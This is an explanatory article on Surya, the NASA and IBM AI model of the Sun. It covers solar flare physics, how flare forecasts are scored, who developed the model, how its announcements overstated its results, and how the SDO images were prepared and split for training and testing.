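# Surya, the NASA and IBM model for forecasting solar flares

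## Solar flares and how forecasts of them are scored

Surya is an AI model of the Sun with 366 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, IBM Research and other institutions built it from satellite images and released it openly in August 2025. NASA's article *NASA, IBM Release Heliophysics AI Foundation Model Trained on Solar Data* (Leese, 2025) reported that Surya can predict solar flares two hours ahead, and Live Science's *IBM and NASA create first-of-its-kind AI* said it can accurately predict violent ones. Whether these claims are true depends largely on what counts as predicting a flare, which solar physicists were debating long before Surya.

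### How a flare happens

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun's atmosphere, powered by magnetic fields. The Sun is made of plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Moving plasma carries magnetic fields with it, so flows inside the Sun stretch and twist them. Where a strong, tangled field breaks through the surface, it forms an active region, usually with a group of dark sunspots, and most large flares start there. NASA's *Solar Flares FAQs* (2022) compares the process to releasing a twisted rubber band. Tension builds until the field snaps into a less strained arrangement, which physicists call magnetic reconnection. The released energy heats the plasma and accelerates particles, and the region brightens at almost every wavelength for minutes or hours.

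*SuryaBench* (Roy, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), a solar dataset paper by members of the Surya team, highlights one part of an active region, the polarity inversion line, where the magnetic field changes from pointing out of the Sun to pointing into it. Energy collects along these lines. When the field there becomes twisted and sheared, thin sheets of electric current can form, and reconnection can begin in them.

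Forecasters can map the magnetic field at the Sun's surface and see that a region is large, complex and strained, but they cannot tell exactly when it will flare. NASA said in 2022 that no one could predict a specific flare, although scientists could measure several factors that make one more likely. A region may flare repeatedly over days or weeks, so a recent flare is a useful sign that another may follow.

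### The A to X classes

Weather satellites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measure the Sun's X-ray output continuously, and the peak reading during a flare determines its class. In *Solar Flares (Radio Blackouts)*, the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center starts class A at 0.00000001 watts per square metre and each of the classes B, C, M and X at ten times the level of the class before. A number after the letter gives the strength within the class, so an M5.2 flare is 5.2 times as strong as an M1.0. Class X has no upper limit, so its numbers can exceed 10.

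The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center is the US government's official forecaster of space weather, or solar disturbances that affect Earth and spacecraft. Its five-step scale for radio blackouts starts at M1 flares. The frequencies below come from its *NOAA Space Weather Scales* and are averages over the Sun's 11-year cycle of activity.

| Flare strength | Peak flux (watts per square metre) | Effect on high-frequency radio, sunlit side of Earth | Average number per cycle |
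|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.00001 | Minor degradation, occasional loss of contact | 2,000 |
| M5 | 0.00005 | Limited blackout, tens of minutes | 350 |
| X1 | 0.0001 | Wide-area blackout, about an hour | 175 |
| X10 | 0.001 | Blackout over most of the sunlit side, one to two hours | 8 |
| X20 | 0.002 | Complete blackout, a number of hours | Fewer than 1 |

Most forecasts predict flares of class M or X, together called M+ flares. These flares are concentrated around the peak of the solar cycle, and weeks can pass without one near its minimum.

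### Flares, ejections and storms

News reports often confuse solar flares, coronal mass ejections and geomagnetic storms. A flare is a burst of radiation. A coronal mass ejection is billions of tons of plasma, with an embedded magnetic field, that the Sun throws into space. A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of Earth's magnetic field caused by an arriving ejection or a fast stream of solar wind (the steady outflow of particles from the Sun). A single reconnection event can produce both a flare and an ejection, and the strongest flares almost always come with an ejection, but either can happen alone.

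Flares and coronal mass ejections differ most in timing. Light from a flare takes about eight minutes to reach Earth, and no signal can travel faster. By the time anyone sees the flare, its X-rays are already striking the upper atmosphere. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center issues an alert when an M5 flare occurs, but this only lets radio operators know why they have lost their signal. A warning has to come before the flare starts, based on signs in the active region. Ejections allow far more time for warning. According to the Center's *Coronal Mass Ejections*, the fastest reach Earth in 15 to 18 hours and slower ones take several days, so forecasters can watch an ejection leave the Sun and estimate whether and when it will hit. A spacecraft between the Sun and Earth often provides a final warning 15 to 60 minutes before the ejection arrives.

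Flares cause radio blackouts. Their X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light knock electrons loose in the lower ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, which then absorbs radio waves between 3 and 30 megahertz that would normally bounce back to the ground. Aircraft and ships on the sunlit side of Earth lose long-distance contact, and satellite navigation can suffer as well. Geomagnetic storms, which come mainly from coronal mass ejections, can damage power grids. They also change the drag on satellites in low orbits and build up electric charge on the satellites' surfaces.

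Astronauts face their greatest danger from solar radiation storms, surges of fast particles that can also disrupt satellite electronics. Flares and ejections can both contribute to these storms. EarthSky, citing NASA, reports in *Is a solar flare the same thing as a CME* that some of a flare's energy goes into particles that reach Earth within tens of minutes. A fast ejection can also drive a shock wave that accelerates more particles. *Surya* (Roy, Schmude and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the model, opens with a list of space weather's effects, including power outages. A flare forecast would help radio operators directly, but it would help grid operators only to the extent that a large flare makes an ejection likely. It would not indicate the ejection's direction or the orientation of its magnetic field, and the strength of a geomagnetic storm depends on both.

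### The usual question

Flare forecasters have largely settled on predicting whether at least one M+ flare will occur in the next 24 hours. Roy and colleagues use Surya to make this prediction, and in *ARENA*, Bauer, Asensio Ramos and colleagues (2026) do the same with a more recent flare model. Most of the operational systems in *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II. Benchmarks, Metrics and Performance Results* (2019) also issued forecasts of this type.

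A "yes" forecast is correct whether the flare comes ten minutes or 23 hours later, and whether there is one flare or six. It need not identify the active region that produces the flare. Systems that take in the whole face of the Sun usually do not identify the region, while others give a separate forecast for each one.

Most systems produce a probability, and somebody then has to choose a threshold above which the forecast counts as "yes". After that, each forecast falls into one of four boxes:

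- True positive (TP): the forecast was "yes" and a flare occurred.
- False positive (FP): the forecast was "yes" and no flare occurred, a false alarm.
- False negative (FN): the forecast was "no" and a flare occurred, a miss.
- True negative (TN): the forecast was "no" and no flare occurred.

### The scores

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, but it works poorly for rare events. If 160 of 1,000 observations of the Sun are followed by an M+ flare within 24 hours, a forecaster who always answers "no" is right 840 times and scores 84% accuracy without predicting a single flare. In *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, Camporeale and Berger (2025) found that a constant "no" over the 9,828 days they examined would have been 79.4% accurate for M-class flares and 97.4% for X-class.

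Researchers therefore use scores that give no credit for this. Four come up again and again:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TSS = TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN)

HSS = 2 (TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FN)(FN + TN) + (TP + FP)(FP + TN)]

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of flares that the forecast caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. F1 is calculated without true negatives, so correct forecasts for a long run of easy quiet days cannot raise it.

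The True Skill Statistic (TSS) is recall minus the share of quiet cases wrongly forecast as flares. It runs from −1 to 1. Always forecasting "no" scores 0/160 − 0/840, or zero, and always forecasting "yes" scores 160/160 − 840/840, also zero.

The Heidke Skill Score (HSS) measures how much a set of forecasts improves on chance, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. The improvement is the number of correct forecasts minus the number expected by chance, given how often flares occur and how often the forecast is "yes". Perfect forecasts score 1, and forecasts no better than chance score 0.

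The table compares the two constant forecasts with a hypothetical model that correctly predicts three quarters of all flares and raises a false alarm in 15% of quiet cases. The last column shows the same model when the Sun is quieter, with 20 flaring cases in 1,000 instead of 160.

| | Always "no", 160 flaring cases | Always "yes", 160 flaring cases | Model, 160 flaring cases | Same model, 20 flaring cases |
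|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FN | 0 / 160 | 160 / 0 | 120 / 40 | 15 / 5 |
| FP / TN | 0 / 840 | 840 / 0 | 126 / 714 | 147 / 833 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 16.0% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| TSS | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| HSS | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

In the first setting, the model is less accurate than a constant forecast of "no". A constant forecast of "yes" has no skill but still scores 0.28 on F1. Between the last two columns, TSS stays the same while precision, F1 and HSS drop sharply.

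### Why rare flares cause trouble

Machine learning researchers call this lopsidedness class imbalance, and it harms a model during training, before scoring begins. The model adjusts its parameters to reduce its average error over the examples. If nearly all the examples are quiet, it can greatly reduce that error by leaning towards "no" everywhere, and the few flares add too little to the average error to correct this. *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of 950,047 magnetic maps of active regions. For 79.9% of the maps, no flare of class C or above followed within 24 hours. M-class flares account for 2.8% of the maps and X-class flares for 0.3%.

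Even those percentages overstate how many distinct examples the data contain, because the maps come from only 1,570 active regions and successive maps of one region look almost alike. The collection has 2,843 maps with an X-class label but far fewer separate X-class flares. Developers can show the model flare examples more often or give errors on them more weight, but Shao and colleagues judge that these measures only partly solve the problem. Near-duplicates can also cause data leakage, an overlap between training and test data that makes a model look better than it is. Splitting the maps at random would put maps of the same region in both sets. To avoid this, the collection's creators assigned each region as a whole to training, validation or testing.

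Studies are also hard to compare because the proportion of flaring cases depends on choices unrelated to forecast quality, such as what counts as a case. Camporeale and Berger counted days for the whole Sun, and 20.6% of them had an M-class flare. Bloomfield, Higgins and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking of Solar Flare Forecasting Methods*, counted each active region on each day, and the figure was 810 out of 22,276, or 3.6%. The studies cover different years, but much of the gap arises because, when several regions are in view, a single flare makes the whole day positive but only one of the regions. The proportion also varies with the phase of the solar cycle.

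Bloomfield and colleagues argued on these grounds that TSS should be the common standard, and gave a short proof. If the number of flaring cases doubles and the forecast catches the same share of them, TP and FN both double. The factor of two cancels out of TP / (TP + FN), so TSS does not change, but it does not cancel out of the HSS formula. *Solar Flare Prediction Using SDO/HMI Vector Magnetic Field Data* (2014) supports this with a test on varying mixtures of quiet and flaring cases. As the number of quiet cases grew, HSS fell towards zero while TSS stayed the same.

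Camporeale and Berger warn that the same steadiness can hide false alarms. When quiet cases vastly outnumber flares, thousands of false alarms can still be a small fraction of the quiet cases, so they barely lower TSS. They write that many papers report a TSS above 0.8 without mentioning that most of the alarms were false. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, turned the average flare rate for each type of sunspot group into a probability. When a probability of 10% or more counted as a "yes", the method caught 568 of 810 cases with an M-class flare but raised 3,832 false alarms, so about 87% of its alarms were wrong. Its TSS was still a respectable 0.52, while its HSS was 0.17.

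More recently, Bauer and colleagues compared two models on observations from 2017. The model that judged each active region separately had a higher TSS, 0.85 against 0.79, but a lower precision, 0.10 against 0.23, meaning that nine out of ten of its alarms were false. Counting by region adds quiet cases, which accounts for some of the difference in precision, but the false alarms would still matter to a satellite operator who had to act on every alarm.

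The proof still holds despite this objection. TSS is the fairer measure for comparing models tested on different mixtures of flares and quiet periods, while precision or HSS better reflects what a user would experience over a given period. HSS can also rank models if they were tested on the same data. TSS can still depend on the choice of data, because the proof assumes that any added cases are as hard to forecast as the old ones. Bauer and colleagues left out observations with no active region in view. Including them would probably add many easy, correct "no" forecasts and raise TSS.

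Scores also depend on the threshold, the minimum probability that counts as a "yes". Camporeale and Berger scored the official US forecasts for M-class flares one day ahead at two thresholds. At 50%, the forecasts caught 53% of flare days, with a precision of 0.62, a TSS of 0.44 and an HSS of 0.47. At 20%, the same forecasts caught 86% of flare days, precision fell to 0.44, TSS rose to 0.58 and HSS fell to 0.43. A developer who tunes the threshold for TSS will therefore report a better TSS than one who leaves it at 50%, but will also raise more false alarms.

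A forecast can also score above zero without a model or any training. The same study tested a baseline called persistence, which predicts an M-class flare tomorrow if one occurred today and none otherwise. It scored 0.46 on both TSS and HSS because flares cluster in time, and more than half of the days with an M-class flare are followed by a day with another.

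## Who built Surya and what they announced

NASA and IBM presented Surya to the public in August 2025. Its developers had already published their plan in *AI Foundation Model for Heliophysics* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposed a single large model for heliophysics, the study of the Sun and its influence on the solar system. Developers train a foundation model once on broad data, and they or others then adapt it to many tasks. Most of the authors worked at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in the same city, or IBM Research.

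### The plan and two earlier models

The data were to come from the Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO), a NASA satellite launched in 2010 that sends down nearly 1.5 terabytes a day. Its archive has contributed to more than 8,400 peer-reviewed publications, according to Guhathakurta (2026) in *The Solar Dynamics Observatory in the Living With a Star Era*. Many researchers had already trained AI models on SDO images, usually a separate model for each task, such as outlining sunspots or estimating the speed of the solar wind.

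Roy and colleagues argued in 2024 that a shared model would help most with rare events such as large flares. Pretraining, the first stage of training, needs no labels, so a model can learn how the Sun usually looks and changes from the whole archive before it trains on the few labelled examples of flares. The group had already prepared about 257 terabytes of images and magnetic maps, covering May 2010 to July 2024 at 12-minute intervals. Planned uses included forecasting flares and the solar wind, and detecting features on the Sun.

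Two other groups published solar foundation models in late 2024. With NASA funding, Walsh, Gass and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Solar Dynamics Observatory*, built SDO-FM from autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. The full archive takes up more than 22 petabytes, so they used a reduced version of about 10 terabytes, with images of 512 by 512 pixels. They then tried the compressed data on four jobs:

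- estimating a standard radio measure of solar activity
- filling in missing images
- correcting for the gradual dimming of SDO's cameras
- standing in for a broken SDO instrument

SDO-FM matched or beat earlier machine-learning methods on these tasks, usually with less training time. The tasks did not include flare forecasting, and Walsh and colleagues acknowledged that this first version could only reproduce results that others had already established. One of those colleagues, Anne Spalding of Trillium Technologies, later co-wrote the Surya paper.

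The second model, Solaris, is closer to Surya because it learns by forecasting. In *Solaris*, Abdul Majid, Sittoni and Tudisco (2024) trained it to use two sets of solar images taken 12 hours apart to predict the set 12 hours later. Its larger version has 109 million parameters according to the abstract and 117 million according to a table in the same paper. In the most persuasive test, the researchers adapted Solaris to an ultraviolet wavelength that was not in its pretraining data. After 25 training steps, it was more accurate than an identical network trained from scratch for 775 steps. For the main 12-hour forecasts, however, they compared only two sizes of Solaris. They did not include a persistence baseline, which assumes that the Sun will not change, so readers cannot tell how much either size improves on that assumption.

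Solaris also worked at 512 by 512 pixels. Surya takes in SDO images at their full 4,096 by 4,096, which is 64 times as many pixels. In 2025, Roy and colleagues made the narrow claim that Surya is the first foundation model in heliophysics to train by forecasting full-resolution SDO images. This is consistent with the earlier models, since SDO-FM did not train by forecasting and Solaris used much smaller images. IBM Research made a broader claim, calling Surya a "first-of-its-kind foundation model for solar physics", which overlooks both earlier models.

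### Who did what

Surya is part of NASA's "5+1" strategy, under which the agency is building a foundation model for each of its five science divisions and one language model to connect them. NASA (2025) traced the project to its Office of the Chief Science Data Officer and its Heliophysics Division. The partners held their kick-off meeting in Huntsville on 2 and 3 October 2024, less than 11 months before the release.

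A team at Marshall called IMPACT (Interagency Implementation and Advanced Concepts Team) led the development. IBM Research worked with IMPACT on the model's architecture, continuing a partnership that began in 2023 with Prithvi, a family of models for Earth observation and weather. NASA Headquarters assembled a separate science team from universities, research institutes and other NASA centres, led by Andrés Muñoz-Jaramillo, a solar physicist at the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Boulder, Colorado. According to SwRI (2025), the science team's 12 members developed the performance measures, corrected the images for ageing instruments and aligned them in space and time.

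Muñoz-Jaramillo's slides, *Surya FM a foundation model in heliophysics*, list the roles in more detail. The table combines that list with NASA's account.

| Group | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| IMPACT team at Marshall, including UAH staff | Leadership of development, data processing, model training |
| IBM Research | Joint design of the architecture, model training and optimisation |
| Southwest Research Institute | Leadership of the science team |
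| Georgia State University | Flare forecasting, outlining of active regions |
| UAH's space plasma centre and the SETI Institute | Solar wind forecasting |
| University of Colorado Boulder | Prediction of the Sun's extreme ultraviolet spectrum |
| Princeton University | Forecasting of new active regions |
| NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center | Work on the Sun in three dimensions |
| NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Work on effects near Earth |

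Marshall's team and UAH's are hard to separate. Muñoz-Jaramillo lists six engineers at IMPACT, and five of them give UAH as an affiliation in the Surya paper. The sixth, Ata Akbari Asanjan, worked for the Universities Space Research Association, a nonprofit research organisation. Sujit Roy, the lead engineer at IMPACT and the paper's first author, has been at UAH since 2022, where he supports the Marshall team. He shares equal credit for the paper with Johannes Schmude, the lead engineer at IBM.

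The list of partners varies between announcements. IBM Research mentioned eight research centres besides IBM and NASA but named only seven. One of the seven, the company Development Seed, is listed in the 2024 plan but not in the Surya paper. The paper also lists Trillium and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which IBM did not name.

The flare specialists at Georgia State University were part of the project and tested Surya on flares, while other members of the science team tested it on their own subjects. These scientists gave the engineers expert advice they needed, since Schmude described the IBM side as newcomers to solar physics. Because the testers were also part of the project, the results announced in August 2025 came from the developers' own tests.

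### The computing time

Training on full-resolution images required far more computing power than a university group normally has. Much of it came through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, a programme led by the US National Science Foundation that gives researchers access to computers, data and AI tools. NVIDIA supported the training through the same programme. In an article about a NASA medal for Roy, UAH said he and the other researchers received about 650,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, worth nearly $5 million. That is equivalent to running a single processor for about 74 years. The final model may have used only part of this time, because developers also use computing time on trial versions.

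Muñoz-Jaramillo described Surya as a test of whether NASA should pay to train large models that many scientists can reuse, since most could not afford to train their own.

### What came out in August 2025

NASA and IBM released Surya on 20 August 2025. They published the trained model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, and the code on GitHub. IBM also made Surya available through TerraTorch, its software library for adapting such models. The team also published SuryaBench, a collection of prepared solar data and test tasks that IBM (2025) called the largest known curated dataset in heliophysics. Researchers can stream the data from Amazon's cloud service while training a model, without first downloading hundreds of terabytes.

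The model's Hugging Face page lists its name as Surya-1.0 and its licence as Apache 2.0, as shown in *Adding TerraTorch library*, a small edit that the user blumenstiel proposed that September. The software directory SourceForge lists the same licence for the code. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the material, even commercially, as long as they keep the required notices. Outside scientists can therefore run Surya on flares they choose and check the developers' results. The release did not include a forecasting service, so anyone who wanted daily flare forecasts from Surya would have had to build a system to produce them.

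NASA corrected its announcement on the day of the release. An editor's note changed the amount of training data from 14 years to nine and the improvement over existing benchmarks from 15% to 16%. The 14-year figure probably came from confusing the archive with the training set, since the team had prepared data from 2010 to 2024 but drew its training images from 2011 to 2019. Both old figures were still in use in 2026. The NASA and IBM profile on Hugging Face gave 14 years, and in March the program scientist for SDO at NASA Headquarters cited about 15%.

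### The two headline claims

Two claims about flares dominated the announcements, and they came from separate experiments. The first is a 16% improvement, which NASA attributed to a test of whether Surya could tell if an M+ flare would occur in the next 24 hours. NASA wrote that Surya beat leading models "by up to 16 percent", so the number is the largest gain and not necessarily the typical one. IBM Research called it an improvement in classification accuracy. The announcements did not specify which score improved or which models Surya was compared with, and the percentage means little without that information.

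The other claim, from NASA's main announcement (2025), is that Surya can make "visual predictions of solar flares two hours into the future". The model generates images of what SDO should see later, in which a flare appears as a bright patch. NASA illustrated the announcement with a forecast for three hours ahead, from 7 January 2014, and wrote in the caption that Surya had predicted how a flare would develop "by looking at its beginning phase". Predicting how a flare will develop once it has started is a different and easier task than predicting one from a quiet active region.

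IBM Research said the two hours doubled the current warning time, because scientists can "tell an hour in advance" whether an active region is likely to flare. This comparison is hard to accept as it stands, because forecasters have long issued probabilities for the next 24 hours. IBM must have had a narrower type of prediction in mind, but it did not define it.

News reports dropped most of the remaining qualifications. The Independent's *First-of-its-kind AI can predict violent solar flares hours before they erupt* (2025) reported that Surya could predict violent solar storms two hours before they left the Sun. Live Science described it as 16% more effective than any other available tool, although the developers had compared it with a limited set of models on one task. NASA also combined the two claims in its data and software highlights for August 2025, crediting Surya with two-hour flare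 predictions 16% more accurate than the benchmark. No experiment in the announcements produced that result. The 16% figure came from the 24-hour test, while the two-hour figure came from the generated images.

NASA's behind-the-scenes article also mixed up different kinds of solar event. It credited Surya with reproducing the geomagnetic storm of 17 March 2015, but its pictures show part of the Sun brightening on 15 March. Surya's images cover only the Sun, so they cannot show a geomagnetic storm.

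### Surya in 2026

Project members were more cautious when speaking to scientists. In slides from a 2026 talk, Muñoz-Jaramillo labelled the model's training task "Highly experimental!" and one of its results "tantalizing, but brittle". The slides also described Surya as competitive in every application the team had tested so far, which is a weaker claim than saying it beat all the alternatives. By then, the team had held a workshop to teach other scientists to adapt the model. More than 100 people attended the introductory part, and over 30 took part in the practical sessions, working on 13 applications.

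Madhulika Guhathakurta, the NASA program scientist who had cited the 15% figure, spoke about Surya at a National Academies panel on 25 March 2026, seven months after the release. In the slides, *AI and Scientific Judgment*, Guhathakurta (2026) called Surya a "NASA–IBM open foundation model" that forecasts "hours in advance", and listed validation frameworks and a transition to operations as next steps.

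Guhathakurta credits both main partners, but many shorter descriptions do not. SwRI introduced Surya as NASA's new model, while Engadget's *IBM and NASA made an open-source AI model for predicting solar weather* reported that IBM had trained it. Muñoz-Jaramillo lists four people at IMPACT and three at IBM who trained the model. Calling Surya the work of Marshall alone is also misleading, although Marshall led the development.

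Surya was released in August 2025, and talks and articles from 2026 describe that same model. There seems to have been no second version by December 2026. The NASA-IBM AI4Science account on Hugging Face also offers *solar_wind_surya*, an offshoot with weights adapted to the solar wind. Some slides use the name HelioFM, which appears to refer to the same project. SDOFMv2's *SDO Foundation Models for Heliophysics (v2)* documents a successor to SDO-FM, not to Surya.

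In August 2026, NASA (2026) reported that researchers in a group called COFFIES had developed an AI model that predicts active regions up to 12 hours before they appear. This is a separate model rather than an update to Surya. The 12 hours refer to the appearance of an active region, which may or may not go on to produce a flare.

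## The solar images Surya learned from

Surya learned from images taken by two of the three instruments on the Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO). The Atmospheric Imaging Assembly (AIA) photographs the Sun's atmosphere in ultraviolet light, and the Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager (HMI) maps the magnetic field and motion at the Sun's surface. Surya does not use data from the third instrument, EVE, which measures the extreme ultraviolet output of the Sun as a whole. SDO observes the entire visible face of the Sun almost continuously. According to Guhathakurta, NASA has made the data public since the mission began, with no period reserved for its own scientists.

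### The 13 channels

For each moment, Surya takes in 13 images, or channels, eight from AIA and five from HMI. Each AIA channel covers a narrow band of wavelengths, measured in angstroms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Atoms in hotter plasma lose more electrons, and the resulting ions glow at different wavelengths, so each band mainly shows plasma near a certain temperature. The table goes roughly from the coolest material to the hottest, with temperatures converted from the logarithms that NASA lists.

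| Channels | What they mainly show | Typical temperature (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| HMI: three magnetic field components, line-of-sight field, line-of-sight velocity | Photosphere, the Sun's visible surface | 5,000 |
| AIA 304 Å | Chromosphere, the layer above the surface, and the transition region | 50,000 |
| AIA 1600 Å | Upper photosphere and transition region | 100,000 |
| AIA 171 Å | Quiet parts of the corona, the outer atmosphere | 630,000 |
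| AIA 193 Å | Corona, and hot plasma in flares | 1.3 million and 20 million |
| AIA 211 and 335 Å | Corona above active regions | 2 to 2.5 million |
| AIA 94 and 131 Å | Flaring regions | 6 to 16 million |

The transition region is the thin layer between the chromosphere and the corona where, as NASA's *SDO Wavelength Graphics* explains, the temperature rises rapidly.

HMI gets all its maps from a single dark line that iron atoms produce in sunlight, at 6173 Å. Plasma moving towards or away from the satellite shifts the line slightly, which gives the line-of-sight velocity. A magnetic field splits the line and polarises its light. From the splitting and polarisation, scientists calculate both the line-of-sight part of the field and the full three-dimensional field, which Surya receives as separate x, y and z components. The full field takes longer to measure well, so HMI maps it only every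 12 minutes, compared with every 45 seconds for the line-of-sight part.

The bands at 94 and 131 Å show a flare most clearly once it has begun. A forecast made a day ahead probably has to rely more on the magnetic maps, which can show energy building up beforehand. Days before the first major flare of the great geomagnetic storm of May 2024, HMI recorded magnetic field emerging through the surface at one of the fastest rates of the mission. Forecasters at the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center already estimate flare probabilities from summary figures calculated from HMI's maps, such as the total magnetic flux of an active region, whereas Surya uses the maps themselves.

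### How the team prepared the images

Raw SDO images differ in ways that have nothing to do with the Sun. The satellite may be tilted, a camera may have aged, or Earth may be closer to the Sun in January than in July. A model could mistake any of these for solar activity, so the developers removed them before training. In the SuryaBench paper, Roy and colleagues describe these steps:

1. They rotated each AIA image so that solar north pointed up, moved the Sun's centre to the centre of the image, and rescaled every channel to 0.6 arcseconds per pixel. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and one pixel covers about 435 kilometres at the middle of the Sun's disk.
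2. They adjusted the brightness for exposure time, which ranged from 0.05 to 2.9 seconds.
3. They multiplied the images by correction factors from the AIA team to make up for ageing sensors. This can push bright pixels above 16,383, the highest value the cameras can record, so they capped the results there. Some detail in the brightest flares may therefore be missing.
4. They converted the HMI maps from 0.5 to 0.6 arcseconds per pixel to match AIA. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the four nearest old ones.
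5. They resized the Sun to a radius of 976 arcseconds in every image, because its apparent size changes as Earth moves along its slightly oval orbit.
6. They kept one set of images every 12 minutes, the rate at which HMI produces its full magnetic maps. If an AIA image was poor at that moment, they looked for a good set within two minutes, and if there was none they dropped the time step.

In the images corrected for ageing, the current solar cycle is brighter than the previous one. The fading sensors had hidden much of that increase. The last step discards far more data than any other, since AIA takes a picture in most channels every 12 seconds and the team kept only one in 60.

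Each finished set has 13 channels of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, or about 218 million numbers. The Sun is about 3,250 pixels across, and the rest of the frame shows the space around it.

The Surya paper, by Roy and colleagues, lists the collection at about 257 terabytes with 2.9% of the data missing, while the SuryaBench paper lists it at about 360 terabytes with 6% missing. The 2.9% figure counts gaps in a single HMI series (18,261 of 623,280 time steps), while the 6% figure covers the whole collection and includes images rejected for poor quality.

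The sizes are harder to reconcile, but 360 terabytes is more plausible than 257. The Surya paper gives a size of about 630 megabytes per file. At one file per time step, the roughly 605,000 available steps would take up about 380 terabytes. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *ML-Ready Multi-Modal Image Dataset from SDO* by Roy, Hegde and colleagues, also gives 360 terabytes. The 257-terabyte figure had already appeared in the 2024 plan, so it may be out of date.

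Sources also disagree on the dataset's end date. The Hugging Face page gives 31 December 2024, but NASA IMPACT's *Surya Bench*, the entry in Amazon's registry of open data, gives 31 July 2024. The Surya paper's total of 623,280 time steps exactly fits the July date. These differences don't affect Surya's pretraining, which used only images from 2011 to 2019.

### Putting the values on a common scale

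Most pixels in a solar image show quiet areas with low values, while a few, in flares and sunspots, have values hundreds or thousands of times higher. If the developers had used the values directly, the rare extremes would have dominated training. Logarithms are the usual remedy because they compress large values much more than small ones. Magnetic field and velocity can be negative, depending on direction, so the developers took the logarithm of the size of each value and then restored the sign.

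This creates a new problem for the magnetic maps. A logarithm also stretches small values apart, and the smallest magnetic readings are mostly instrument noise. Roy and colleagues put the noise in HMI's line-of-sight maps at about 15 gauss, the unit of magnetic field strength, while the strongest fields reach about 4,500 gauss. With an ordinary logarithm, readings below 15 gauss would take up about a third of the scale. The developers therefore multiplied every value by 0.01 first. The complete formula for a value x is:

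Scaled value = [sign(x) × ln(1 + |0.01x|) − μ] / (σ + ε)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and adding 1 makes the logarithm zero when x is zero. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel's values after the logarithm, so all 13 channels end up with an average of 0 and a similar spread. The constant ε, 0.00000001, prevents division by zero.

The logarithm of 1 plus a small number is almost equal to that number, so the factor of 0.01 keeps weak fields close together near zero, and compression only begins as values pass about 100 gauss. The next table shows how far along the scale from 0 to 4,500 gauss different fields fall, before the final adjustment for mean and spread.

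| Field strength (gauss) | Position with an ordinary logarithm | Position with the factor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (noise level) | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 55% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 63% |
| 4,500 | 100% | 100% |

Noise takes up about a twenty-fifth of the scale instead of a third. Fields between 1,000 and 4,500 gauss, which occur in sunspots, take up 37% instead of 18%. The developers called the factor a compromise between a full logarithm and none. They applied it to all 13 channels, although they justified it only in terms of magnetic noise.

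Surya's developers report the error of a predicted image in these scaled units, so readers cannot convert an error of 0.2 directly into gauss or brightness.

### Keeping the test images separate

The developers divided each year from 2011 to 2019 in the same way for pretraining:

| Days of the year | Dates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 1 to 14 January | Buffer, not used |
| 15 to 31 | 15 to 31 January | Testing |
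| 32 to 45 | 1 to 14 February | Buffer, not used |
| 46 onward | From 15 February to the end of the year | Training |

Over nine years, this gives 153 days for testing and 2,882 for training, before subtracting gaps in the data.

The buffers are there to prevent data leakage. Two solar images taken 12 minutes apart are almost identical, so with a random split Surya could have scored well on the test images by memorizing near copies in the training data.

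Images taken days apart can also overlap because they show the same active regions. Seen from Earth, the Sun rotates about once every 27 days, so a region takes roughly two weeks to cross the visible face. The SuryaBench paper recommends separating training and test data by at least half a rotation, or about 13.5 days. Surya's 14-day buffers just meet this minimum. *SARD* (2025), a paper on a system that detects active regions, uses a 14-day gap for the same reason.

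A gap of half a solar rotation does not remove every overlap between the training and test data. A long-lived region at the centre of the disk on 31 December, in the training data, can pass around the far side and return to the centre on 27 January, in the test data. This is a much weaker form of leakage than near-identical images, because the region will have changed a good deal in 27 days. Bauer and colleagues left a full month, longer than one rotation, between the training and validation data for their flare model.

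It is unclear how much such overlap affects results. In *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict flares of class C or above from magnetic maps of single active regions. They tested it on about 3,100 maps of regions that were not in its training data and a similar number of maps of regions that were. The scores differed only slightly, which they took to mean that overlap may inflate results somewhat. Their network gave a yes-or-no answer for one region at a time, so the effect on a model that predicts whole images could be larger or smaller.

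Many flare researchers keep each active region entirely in training or in testing. Surya's developers had to divide their data by time instead, because one image of the full Sun often contains several regions of different ages. *The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* (2026) warns that splitting by year can leave a test period without any major flares. Taking test days from every year, as Surya's developers did, reduces that risk, but all of the test images come from the second half of January.

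Two of the flares that the developers used to demonstrate Surya's predictions, on 7 January 2014 and 13 January 2015, are in the first buffer rather than the test period. Roy and colleagues consider them far enough from the training data that leakage is not a concern. But the 2014 flare came only seven days after the last training images, about half the separation that the SuryaBench paper recommends.

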